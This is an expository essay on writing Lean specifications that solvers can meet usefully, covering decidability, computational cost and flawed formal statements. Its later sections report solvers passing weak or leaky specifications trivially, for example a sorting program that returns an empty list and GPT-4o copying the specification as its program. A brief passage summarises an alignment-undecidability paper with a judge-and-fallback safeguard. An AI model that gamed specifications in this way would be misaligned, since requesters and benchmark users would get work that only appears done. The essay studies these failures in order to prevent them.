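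A search doesn't need a full test if each "yes" has a certificate. To find a program that stops, we can run the first program on our list for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. If any program on the list stops, this will find one, even though no test can decide for every program whether it stops. In effect, we are searching for a program together with the number of steps it takes to stop.

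These situations are easy to confuse in Lean because a solver can use excluded middle to declare any condition decidable. `Nat.find` then still has a value, but Lean accepts the definition only if it is marked `noncomputable`. Mathlib has a similar function, `Nat.nth`, that accepts any condition and can return the first number that meets it, and it is marked `noncomputable` for the same reason. The requester should therefore supply the decision procedure along with the condition.

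Equality of real numbers causes the most trouble in practice. Take an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the nth term is 1 if the even number 2n + 2 is not a sum of two primes, and 0 if it is. Each term is easy to calculate. Now let

r = a₁/2 + a₂/4 + a₃/8 + …

where a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the terms. We can calculate r as precisely as we like, and r = 0 exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. If r is greater than 0, a single 1 in the sequence will confirm it. But no finite number of 0s can confirm that r is 0.

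Constructive mathematicians call the missing step the limited principle of omniscience:

> For every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, either every term is 0 or some term is 1.

In classical logic this is a case of excluded middle. Read as a task, it requires a method that takes any such sequence and determines which alternative holds. If the nth term is 1 exactly when a given program has stopped by step n, the method would decide whether the program ever stops, and Turing showed that no method can do this for every program. A general test for whether a real number is 0 would give us such a method when applied to sums like r, so no such test exists either.

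For a task like "find a real number x with x⁵ − x − 1 = 0", a search has two problems. The real numbers can't be listed, and no amount of approximation will confirm that the result is exactly 0. It is better to ask for two rational numbers less than 0.0001 apart at which the polynomial has opposite signs. Since the polynomial is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere between them. This condition is decidable, and a search will find a suitable pair because the polynomial changes sign between x = 1, where it is −1, and x = 2, where it is 29.

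### Programs that must work for every input

When the requested object is a program, the condition usually concerns its behaviour on all inputs. If the condition depends only on what a program computes, and some programs meet it while others don't, then by Rice's theorem no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program meets it.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for whether programs stop. Suppose we could test whether any given program always returns a number larger than its input. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, we write a new program that takes a number n, runs M on i, ignores the result and returns n + 1. If M stops on i, the new program always returns a number larger than its input. If M doesn't stop, the new program never returns anything. Our test would distinguish the two cases, so it would decide whether M stops on i.

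This doesn't prevent a requester from getting a program that works. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, and the solver can choose one that comes with a proof:

```lean
def larger : {f : Nat → Nat // ∀ n, n < f n} :=
  ⟨fun n => n + 1, fun n => Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

Checking the proof is a finite calculation, even though the condition has no general test. However, the requester will reject some programs that meet the condition, because they have no Lean proof. If every program had a Lean proof either that it met the condition or that it didn't, we could test any program by searching through all Lean proofs until we found one of the two. Rice's theorem rules out such a test, so some programs have no proof either way (assuming that Lean doesn't prove falsehoods). These include programs that do meet the condition. If all programs that met it had proofs, we could confirm every "yes". By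 the same kind of construction as before, we could then confirm every case in which a program never stops, which no general method can do.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI systems. They suppose there is a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output an AI system might give for each input. No general procedure can determine whether the judge would accept every output of an arbitrary AI system. They propose building systems from parts and operations that have proofs, instead of testing a finished system. They also note that a neural network that takes L bits and always stops is an exception, because it has only 2^L possible inputs and one could in theory try them all.

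Melo and colleagues' most practical proposal is to run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a fallback that the judge is known to accept. As long as the network and the judge always stop, the combined system provably meets the condition, and the proof requires no understanding of the network. However, a system that always gave the fallback would also meet the condition. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may make the system less useful, and that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

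### Proving possession without handing over the object

A solver can use the Fermat test to prove that a number has a nontrivial factor without finding one. A solver can also have the requested object and prove that it does without revealing it. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. The solver has coloured the nodes of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The two sides then repeat a short exchange many times. The solver swaps the three colours around at random and puts each node's colour in a locked box. The requester picks an edge, the solver opens the boxes at its two ends, and the requester checks that the colours differ. (In practice the boxes are encrypted messages that the solver can't alter afterwards.)

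A solver without a valid colouring must have at least one bad edge in every round. If the graph has 100 edges and the requester picks one at random, the requester has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a bad edge each round. The solver's chance of getting through 1,000 rounds undetected is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The requester never learns the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours and the solver swaps the colours around again before the next round.

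The exchange shows that a colouring exists and that the solver has one. If someone could repeatedly return the solver to the moment after it locked the boxes, and ask about a different edge each time, they could read off the entire colouring. A solver that can answer for every edge must therefore have a colouring in some recoverable form. The colouring stays secret because the requester can't return the solver to that earlier moment. *Strong and Hiding Distributed Certification of Bipartiteness* (2025) studies a related way of withholding the object, in which the nodes of a network check certificates locally to confirm that a two-colouring exists, without the certificates revealing one.

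Someone who wants to use the colouring should not accept any of these proofs in its place. The specification has to ask for the colours themselves, which the requester can then check edge by edge. The secret version is useful earlier, for instance when a buyer wants to be sure that a seller has the colouring before paying for it.

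## Limiting the cost of finding, checking and using the object

If a graph with 100 nodes has a three-colouring, a program can find one by trying all 3^100 possibilities in turn. The program is computable and easy to prove correct, so it meets every requirement of constructive logic, but it may have to try about 5 × 10^47 colourings.

Whenever there are finitely many candidates and the condition is decidable, the same method either finds an object or shows that there is none. In these cases constructive logic excludes nothing that classical logic allows, so a requester who needs the answer by a certain time has to specify that separately.

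Kurt Gödel raised a similar point in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson (2011) discusses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. No general procedure can decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof, but a computer can decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. With binary symbols and n = 1,000, there are more than 2^1000 strings, too many to try in the lifetime of the universe. Gödel asked whether a much faster method exists, and his question became the P versus NP problem.

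Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n², and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2^n. This is only a rule of thumb, since, as Aaronson notes, a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000.

### A winning move that nobody can name

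In the game of Chomp, two players take turns to choose a square of a rectangular chocolate bar and eat it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can win. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) give the standard proof in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom-right square. If that move wins, the claim holds. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply. But any reply would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position.

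This proof does not give a winning move. It applies excluded middle to the statement that eating the corner wins. The proof is still valid in constructive logic because Chomp is finite, so a program can search every line of play to find which case holds, and that exhaustive search is the constructive version of the proof.

The search soon requires too much computation. The uneaten part of a bar always has a staircase-shaped edge, so a bar with *a* rows and *b* columns has as many positions as there are ways to choose *a* things from *a* + *b*. A 3 × 4 bar has 35. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, used code written by Claude to solve the 10 × 45 bar, which has about 29 billion positions, in under half an hour on 13 processor cores. The results cover every smaller bar that fits inside it. They show that the 10 × 42 bar has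 exactly three winning first moves, which answers a request from Doron Zeilberger and a collaborator for a bar with at least three. The two had also asked for all the winning first moves on the 1001 × 1003 bar, but Padhi did not solve that bar, whose number of positions has 602 digits.

On the 1001 × 1001 bar, however, a winning first move is easy to name. The first player eats the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, along with everything below and to the right of it. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the first player then copies each of the opponent's moves, answering a move in the row with the same move in the column and vice versa. *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) lists square bars, along with bars of one or two rows, among the few cases with a simple solution. Sheiner (2026) proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that a three-row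 bar always has only one winning first move, so guessing is a poor strategy there.

There may be no such shortcut in general. If the first player in a game without draws begins by choosing which side to play, one of the choices must win, because one side or the other can force a win. But naming that choice requires working out who wins the original game. Bodwin and Grossman also proved that finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of games that includes Chomp, meaning that the task is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result concerns the whole class, and Chomp itself may be easier. Winning moves in these games also generally have no short certificate, so a requester who received a winning move might be unable to confirm that it wins.

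### Three costs in one colouring

Every two of 32 points are joined by a line, and the task is to colour each of the 496 lines red or blue so that no ten points have all the lines between them in one colour. Paul Erdős proved in 1947 that such a colouring exists, but his proof did not give one. *Some recent results in Ramsey theory* (2026) credits his argument with starting the probabilistic method.

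Toss a coin for each line. Ten points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that these all come out the same colour is 2 · 2^−45 = 2^−44. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten points, so the expected number of one-coloured sets is

64,512,240 × 2^−44 ≈ 0.0000037.

If every colouring contained a one-coloured set, this average would be at least 1. It is less than 1, so some colouring has none, and fewer than four colourings in a million have any. A requester can toss the coins and then check all 64,512,240 sets on a laptop.

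Exhaustive search is a much worse way to find a colouring. Suppose the program starts with every line red and changes the lines among the first ten points last. Its first 2^451 colourings will all fail because every line among those ten points will still be red.

With 1,024 points and sets of 20, the expected number of one-coloured sets is about 7 × 10^−16, so a random colouring almost certainly works. But there are about 5 × 10^41 sets of 20, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than a million times the age of the universe to check them all.

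The work of checking depends on the method as well as the colouring. A better method builds up one-coloured sets a point at a time and drops a set as soon as two of its lines differ in colour. For a random colouring, this produces about 670 billion one-coloured sets on average, which is manageable. The requester could skip the check after tossing the coins personally, but not if a solver supplied the colouring, because the solver could colour all the lines among 20 chosen points red and the rest at random, and spot checks would almost certainly miss it.

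For smaller forbidden sets, finding the colouring is the hard part. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) gives a red and blue colouring of the lines between 344 points in which no eight points have only red lines between them and no ten have only blue. A random colouring would have about 17 million all-red sets of eight. An AI coding agent, guided by Cremer, wrote and ran a search that started from published colourings, added points and removed the forbidden sets this created. Two independently written programs then checked the result exhaustively.

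The third thing to limit is the time and storage needed to use the colouring. The colours for 1,024 points fit in a file of about 65 kilobytes. For sets of 100, Erdős's argument gives colourings of 2^50 points, which have about 6 × 10^29 lines between them, and nobody could store that many colours. Using such a colouring requires a rule that takes two points and quickly returns a colour.

| Points | Size of forbidden sets | Coin tosses to produce a colouring | Sets in a direct check | How to use it |
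|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 496 | 64,512,240 | Look up a colour |
| 1,024 | 20 | 523,776 | About 5 × 10^41 | Look up a colour |
| 2^50 | 100 | About 6 × 10^29 | Far more still | Only with a rule |

Mathematicians who look for such rules call them explicit constructions, and they define "explicit" by a time limit. Barak (2006), in *A Simple Explicit Construction of an n^Õ(log n)-Ramsey Graph*, calls a graph explicit if a program can write out the whole graph in time polynomial in the number of points. The graph is "very explicit" if a program can determine, in time polynomial in the logarithm of that number, whether two given points are joined. That logarithm is roughly the length of a point's label (50 bits for 2^50 points). Without a time limit, "explicit" would exclude nothing, because a short program can compute "the first colouring on the list that works".

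Nearly every colouring reaches Erdős's bound, but *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (Ihringer and Mattheus, 2026) reports that no known explicit construction avoids one-coloured sets of size s on C^s points for any fixed C greater than 1. Erdős offered $100 for one that does. The paper's own construction, first supplied by ChatGPT 5.6 and then revised, joins two points exactly when a certain algebraic expression equals zero. This rule is easy to use, but the construction covers far fewer points than a random colouring.

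### Fast tests that nobody can write down

A requester can ask for a fast program and receive only a proof that one exists. A graph H is a minor of a graph G if we can turn G into H by deleting nodes, deleting edges or merging the two ends of an edge. A family of graphs is minor-closed if every minor of a member also belongs to the family. For example, the graphs we can draw without crossing edges form a minor-closed family, because deleting and merging don't create crossings.

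Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that in any infinite collection of graphs, one is a minor of another. So every minor-closed family has a finite list of forbidden minors, and a graph belongs to the family exactly when it contains none of them. For the family of graphs that can be drawn without crossings, the two forbidden minors are the graph with five nodes and an edge between every two, and the graph with two groups of three nodes and an edge from each node to every node in the other group.

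For each fixed graph H, Robertson and Seymour also found a test for whether H is a minor of G. It takes time at most proportional to n³, where n is the number of nodes in G. Membership in any minor-closed family can therefore be tested in cubic time, by checking G for each graph on the family's list of forbidden minors. *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time* (2024) reduces the time for each minor test to n^(1+o(1)) multiplied by a factor that depends on H, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

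The proof supplies neither the list nor a limit on its length. The requester is in the same position as with √2^√2, except that there are infinitely many candidate programs instead of two pairs of numbers. In 1988, Michael Fellows and Michael Langston pointed out an odd consequence. Nobody had known any procedure, fast or slow, for deciding whether a graph can be placed in space so that none of its cycles forms a knot, but the proof implied that a cubic-time procedure exists.

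Fellows and Langston later showed how to close the gap for most of the known applications. Their approach works when members of the family have certificates and a fast membership test would help us find them. For example, take the graphs that we can draw without crossings after removing at most five nodes. The removed nodes are the certificate, and we can look for them one at a time by testing whether what remains needs at most four more removals, then three, and so on. In outline, the program starts with an empty list of forbidden minors and proceeds as follows:

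1. If G contains a graph on the list, answer "no".
2. Otherwise, treat the list as complete and use it to look for a certificate. If one turns up, answer "yes".
3. If none turns up, the list is incomplete. Go through all graphs in order of size until a missing forbidden minor appears, add it to the list and start again.

In the example, the program keeps a separate list for each number of removals. Both answers are always correct, even if the list never becomes complete. The third step can happen only finitely many times, and the total time it takes depends on the family but not on G. So we have an actual program and a proof that it runs in polynomial time, but its running time includes a constant whose size may be unknown.

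Fellows and Langston also proved that no general method can compute the list from a program that tests membership. To see why, take any program M and let the family contain every graph G for which M doesn't stop within as many steps as G has nodes. This family is minor-closed, because a minor never has more nodes than the original graph, and membership is easy to test by running M for that many steps. The list is empty exactly when M never stops, because only then does every graph belong to the family. A method that always produced the list would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

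### Objects that must exist but are hard to find

Complexity theorists use the term total search problem for a task in which a solution always exists and is easy to check. Bodwin and Grossman give the example of a circuit that turns n bits into n − 1 bits. There are twice as many inputs as possible outputs, so two different inputs must give the same output. We can check a proposed pair by running the circuit twice, but finding one by trying inputs at random might take about 2^150 runs when n is 300.

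The best-known case comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses actions with certain probabilities, and no player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual computational task is to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small amount ε by switching. Checking a proposed answer is easy, since we only have to calculate what each player would get from each action.

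Finding an equilibrium seems to be hard for a reason we can picture with arrows. Take a huge finite set of points, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. If a point has an arrow going out but none coming in, a path starts there and must end at another point. Following the arrows is a constructive way to find that end, but the path may be exponentially long. The class PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding such an end. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink in proportion to 1 divided by a polynomial in the size of the game. A fast method for finding such equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

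The computing time depends on how accurate the answer has to be. With ε = 1, any choice of probabilities qualifies. For two players, Deng and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method that achieves an ε of about 0.31. But *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that for some smaller fixed ε the task takes roughly n^(log n) steps when each player has n actions, assuming that finding the end of a path takes exponential time. For 1,000 actions, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 10^30 steps. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues extended this kind of lower bound to every fixed ε below 1, for games with enough players. A requester who can accept a gain of 0.31 in a two-player game should therefore put that number in the condition instead of asking for "an equilibrium".

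Assumptions about hardness can be wrong. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a set of constraints on yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each constraint. Deng and colleagues note that the new methods don't contradict the corresponding assumption for PPAD, which already allows for savings of this size. The practical effect is also small. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats brute force only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

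### A logic whose proofs give fast programs

Some logics are weak enough that a proof that an object exists also limits the object's size. In bounded arithmetic, induction applies only to statements in which every "for all" and "there is" has a stated limit. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes a theorem by Rohit Parikh about one such theory. If the theory proves that for every x there is a y that meets some bounded condition, it also proves that there is such a y no larger than a fixed polynomial in x. It cannot prove, for example, that 2^x exists for every x, because 2^x outgrows every polynomial. When x has 100 digits, 2^x is too long for anyone to write out.

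Parikh's theorem limits the size of the answer but not the time needed to find it. In the 1980s, Samuel Buss devised a theory, S¹₂, that limits both. Ordinary induction gets from 0 to x in x steps. Induction in S¹₂ goes from half of x (rounded down) to x, so it needs only as many steps as x has binary digits. It also applies only to statements of roughly the form "there is a short object that passes a fast test". *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives a version of Buss's witnessing theorem, which for conditions φ of this form amounts to the following:

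> If S¹₂ proves that for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y), then there is a polynomial-time program f such that φ(x, f(x)) holds for every x.

*From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) notes that S¹₂ can also handle every polynomial-time computation in this way, so the match is exact. S¹₂ uses classical logic, including excluded middle, so the guarantee comes from its restriction on induction.

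The Fermat argument about 91 shows how strong that restriction is. If S¹₂ could prove that every odd number above 1 that fails the Fermat test has a factor other than 1 and itself, Buss's theorem would give a polynomial-time program that finds such a factor. So if no such program exists, S¹₂ cannot prove this fact. Lean proves it easily because its logic is far stronger. For the same reason, a Lean proof that an object exists implies nothing about the time needed to find it.

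### Writing the budget down

Lean's logic doesn't limit the work of finding, checking or using an object, so the specification has to. It should state which kind of work it limits, because limiting one kind can shift work onto someone else. For example, a solver asked to factor a number could spend a month finding a factor and submit the numeral, or it could submit a search program and leave the requester to run it.

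A limit on the cost of finding the object belongs in the contract or the benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open problems of Erdős to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none. Because every model had the same budget for each problem, the scores can be compared, unlike announced successes whose costs are unknown. A failure shows only that $300 was not enough for that model.

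**Running time.** For a single object, the requester can run the earlier test file under a timer:

```sh
timeout 60 lake env lean Check.lean
```

This stops Lean after 60 seconds. It accepts the numeral 7 and rejects the search program when the number has 600 digits. The specification should also name the computer and the memory limit.

A rule that must be fast for every input is harder to specify. Lean treats two functions as equal if they always return the same outputs, so a theorem about a function cannot refer to how long the function takes to run. The requester can instead define a simple machine in Lean, including how to count its steps, and ask for a program for that machine and a proof that the program stops within, say, n² steps on inputs of length n. If the solver defined the count, it could leave steps out. The bound should include any constants, since "polynomial time" would allow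 the minor test with its unknown constant.

A limit on length stops a solver from sending a table too large to store or read. For the colouring of 2^50 points, the requester could ask for a program of at most 10,000 characters. A program that short could still search through the possible colourings for the first one that works, so it also needs a time limit, such as one second to return the colour of any line.

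The requester should supply the checking program with the task and state how long it may run. If the program cannot finish in time, the solver has to provide a certificate that makes the check faster. For the colouring of 1,024 points, the specification could name the checker that builds up one-coloured sets and allow it one day. A colouring designed to slow that checker down would then fail even if it met the condition, so the solver should be able to run the same checker before submitting.

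The requester should measure these limits rather than rely on the solver's claims. Padhi found that Claude regularly proposed computations without estimating how long they would take, and gave unreliable estimates when asked. He instead timed a small case and used the known growth rate to estimate how long the full one would take.

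## Testing the condition for solutions nobody wants

An object can be explicit, easy to check and quick to compute and still be useless, because the condition allows something the requester never meant. This happened with number 728 in the online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, which concerns how far a + b can exceed n when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Given positive numbers ε and C, the published wording asked for positive whole numbers a, b and n such that

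- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, and
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.

Setting a = b = n meets every condition, but we learn nothing about factorials from it. Both a! b! and n! (a + b − n)! then equal n! · n!, so the first divides the second. The sum a + b is 2n, which exceeds n + C log n once n is large, and a and b exceed εn whenever ε is less than 1.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) mentions one way to exclude such answers, which is to require that a and b be at most (1 − ε)n. The *Formal Conjectures* project chose another. Its repaired Lean statement keeps the first two conditions and replaces the third with

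C log n < a + b − n < C′ log n.

This has to be possible for every sufficiently small ε, every positive C and every C′ greater than C. If a = b = n, the middle term is n, which exceeds C′ log n for large n.

Some empty answers still work after the repair. If ε = 0.01, C = 1 and C′ = 2, then a = n = 100 and b = 5 meet the conditions, because log 100 is about 4.6 and the two sides of the division are again equal. Such answers can't prove the whole statement, since it also covers values like C = 0.001 and C′ = 0.002. With a = n, b would then have to be greater than 0.01n but less than 0.002 log n, and no whole numbers fit. If the statement asked for infinitely many answers, empty ones would not be enough for any choice of values, because b can lie between εn and C′ log n for only finitely many n.

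In January 2026, Sothanaphan published a write-up of a proof of this stronger version, which gives infinitely many answers for any C and C′. In these answers, b is n/2 and a is slightly larger. Kevin Barreto had obtained the proof with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* comments that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

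### The easier of two questions

It isn't clear which question Erdős meant in Problem 124. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we write every sufficiently large whole number as a sum of the powers 1, d, d² and so on, using each power at most once for each d?

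The answer is yes, and the proof is short. List all the powers in order of size, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, .... Let x be the next power on the list. For each d, the powers smaller than x add up to (dʲ − 1)/(d − 1), where dʲ is the first power that is at least x. This sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so over all the chosen numbers the smaller powers add up to at least x − 1. Suppose the powers before x can make every total from 0 up to their full sum S. Since x is at most S + 1, adding x lets us make every total up to S + x. By induction, we can make every whole number.

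In the harder version, the powers start from dᵏ for some k of at least 1, and the chosen numbers have no common factor. The proof then fails at the first step. If we choose 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, those are also the smallest powers, so we can't make 1, 2 or 5. We need another argument to show that the gaps eventually stop.

Aristotle proved the easier version in Lean in November 2025. In a discussion on the Lean forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure 1997 collections. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper, and the proof does not appear to address it. Bloom thought that Erdős, who died in 1996, might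 have known the easy argument and simply miswritten the question in the collections. He called this pure speculation, and pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate Lean statement for each version and credits Aristotle only with the easier one. The earlier Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it.

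### How 291 formal statements went wrong

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. They sort the errors into six kinds, grouped into three levels according to whether the fault lies in the translation into Lean, in something the source left unstated, or in the source itself.

| Level | Kind of error | Example | Corrections |
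|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Misplaced brackets change what a limit applies to | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A definition overlooks how Lean treats 0 | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean version omits a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source means "for all large N" but doesn't write it | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | "At most" turns into "exactly" when a later paper repeats the problem | 15 (5%) |
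| Source | Mathematical | Problem 728 lacks an upper bound | 1 (0.3%) |

One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients for powers above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition until someone restricted it to powers up to the degree.

In one problem from his list, Ben Green considers two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some member of one plus some member of the other must be composite. He left implicit that N is large, and the Lean version also allowed N = 1. In that case both sets must be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so a solver could have disproved the Lean version with this case alone.

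These examples show that a wrong statement is often too strong, in which case an honest solver fails or disproves it. A statement that is too weak is worse for the requester because the solver succeeds. The project audited 100 statements it uses to compare AI systems and found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of those three had a trivial shortcut.

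Weak statements were therefore fairly rare in that sample, but half of the 100 were tests, textbook facts and basic lemmas, which are easier to get right than research problems. By the project's own account, 14% is a lower bound. The rate may well be higher for open problems, since they have no known proof to compare with the statement.

Besides having people review every contribution, the project looks for errors in three ways:

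- **Test lemmas.** Contributors prove small facts about each new definition. A lemma stating that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection.
- **Proofs and disproofs.** AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and to disprove the statements in the collection. People inspect what it finds, which is mostly errors in the statements.
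- **Comparison with the source.** AI systems compare the Lean version with the original text and flag differences for a person to judge.

This work sometimes leads to a correction in the source. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. After several attempts to formalise it, the catalogue added hypotheses, including that no such power divides every value of f. Without that hypothesis, the answer could be no for a trivial reason.

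### A sorting program that returns nothing

Programs have the same problem. Suppose a requester wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks only that the output be in order:

```lean
def GoodSort (xs ys : List Nat) : Prop := ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem lazySort_ok : ∀ xs, GoodSort xs (lazySort xs) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

Here xs is the input and ys is the output, and the condition requires each number in ys to be at most as large as every later one. The program `lazySort` is computable and fast, but it ignores its input and returns the empty list. It provably meets the condition because an empty list has no numbers that could be out of order.

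The obvious repairs exclude the empty list but still allow other bad outputs. The table shows what a program that does as little as possible could return for the list [2, 1, 1] as the requester adds one clause at a time.

| Clause added | A bad output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
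| Every number in the input occurs in it | [1, 2, 2] |

The last output has the right length and the right numbers, but the wrong number of each. What the requester wants is a rearrangement of the input, which Lean calls a permutation. That one clause replaces the last three, and a few test lemmas can check the result:

```lean
def GoodSort (xs ys : List Nat) : Prop :=
  ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs

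example : GoodSort [2, 1, 1] [1, 1, 2] := by unfold GoodSort; decide
example : ¬ GoodSort [2, 1, 1] []        := by unfold GoodSort; decide
example : ¬ GoodSort [2, 1, 1] [1, 2, 2] := by unfold GoodSort; decide
```

Now each input has only one possible output. If the task were to sort a list of people by age, an input could have several, because two people of the same age could appear in either order. The requester would have to decide whether their order matters.

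*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a weak specification in FVAPPS, a collection of 4,715 programming problems whose specifications a language model wrote. The specification is for a problem in which a candidate can buy each vote at that voter's price or get it free once enough others have agreed, and the program has to find the lowest total cost. It requires that the answer be at least 0 and at most the sum of all the prices, and that it be 0 in two easy cases. A program that always returns 0 meets these requirements.

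### Specifications that contain the program

A specification can also contain the solution. A natural way to specify the Fibonacci numbers is to require that f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(n + 2) = f(n) + f(n + 1). A solver can copy these three equations as its program, and the proof then amounts to comparing the equations with themselves. Thakur and colleagues also show GPT-4o doing this with a palindrome task. The specification equated the answer with a logical expression, so the model used that expression as its program and proved it correct by unfolding the definitions.

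Letting a solver copy its program from the specification is a serious fault in a benchmark, because the solver hasn't had to write one. It matters less to a requester who wants a program that works. The copied Fibonacci program is correct, although it calls itself about 40 billion times to compute f(50), so a time limit would exclude it. The greater danger is that a solver will copy a mistake in the specification, because the proof will still go through.

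Thakur and colleagues built CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems, to avoid both weak and leaking specifications. People wrote the specifications by hand and tried to state what the result must satisfy without stating how to compute it. For Fibonacci numbers, the specification defines a relation between n and the result by three rules. Lean can check a proof that a particular pair satisfies the relation, but it can't run the relation to get the result from n. The specification for the sum of x and y is "result − x − y = 0". Thakur and colleagues call these specifications non-computable, but the term applies only to the condition, and the solver's program still has to run.

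In both examples the specification barely hides the solution, since anyone who can do algebra will recover x + y. But it does force the solver to write a separate program and prove that it meets the specification. Given a rewritten palindrome specification, GPT-4o produced a sensible program that compared the list with its reverse, but its proof failed. Some tasks don't seem to allow such rewriting. The MD5 checksum of a file is defined by a long calculation, so a specification has to contain that calculation. Thakur and colleagues left the MD5 problem out.

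### What the benchmarks for verified programs measure

CLEVER has two stages. In the first, the solver reads an English description, writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the second, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, which allowed ten minutes per problem, the only problem for which any model completed both stages was adding two integers.

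*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the tests with newer AI agents and much more time. The agents did far better, but they also reported that many reference specifications were wrong. The paper lists 80 of the 161 as flawed, and the CLEVER team accepted every case. The people who wrote these specifications had spent an average of 25 minutes on each one and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work.

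Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 had errors related to how Lean expresses things. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of the intended "if P then Q". For example, if a program only has to work for positive numbers, its specification should say "if n is positive, the result is correct", which any result satisfies when n is 0. If it instead says "n is positive and the result is correct", no program can meet it for every n, because it is false when n is 0 whatever the program returns. Other errors made the specification too weak. For example, "the result is empty exactly when the list is empty, or the result is correct" accepts any non-empty result for a non-empty list.

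The results depend heavily on how one counts success:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program proved correct, 78 problems with sound references | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Both stages by CLEVER's own rule, all 161 problems | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved correct against the agent's own defensible specification, 157 feasible problems | 96% | 90% | 75% |

An additional run raised Claude's score on the second measure to 59. The third measure is the most generous because it relies on the agents' own judgement of which specifications are defensible, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work by hand. The four problems the third measure excludes can't be solved as the benchmark states them, including one that requires a proof of the Collatz conjecture.

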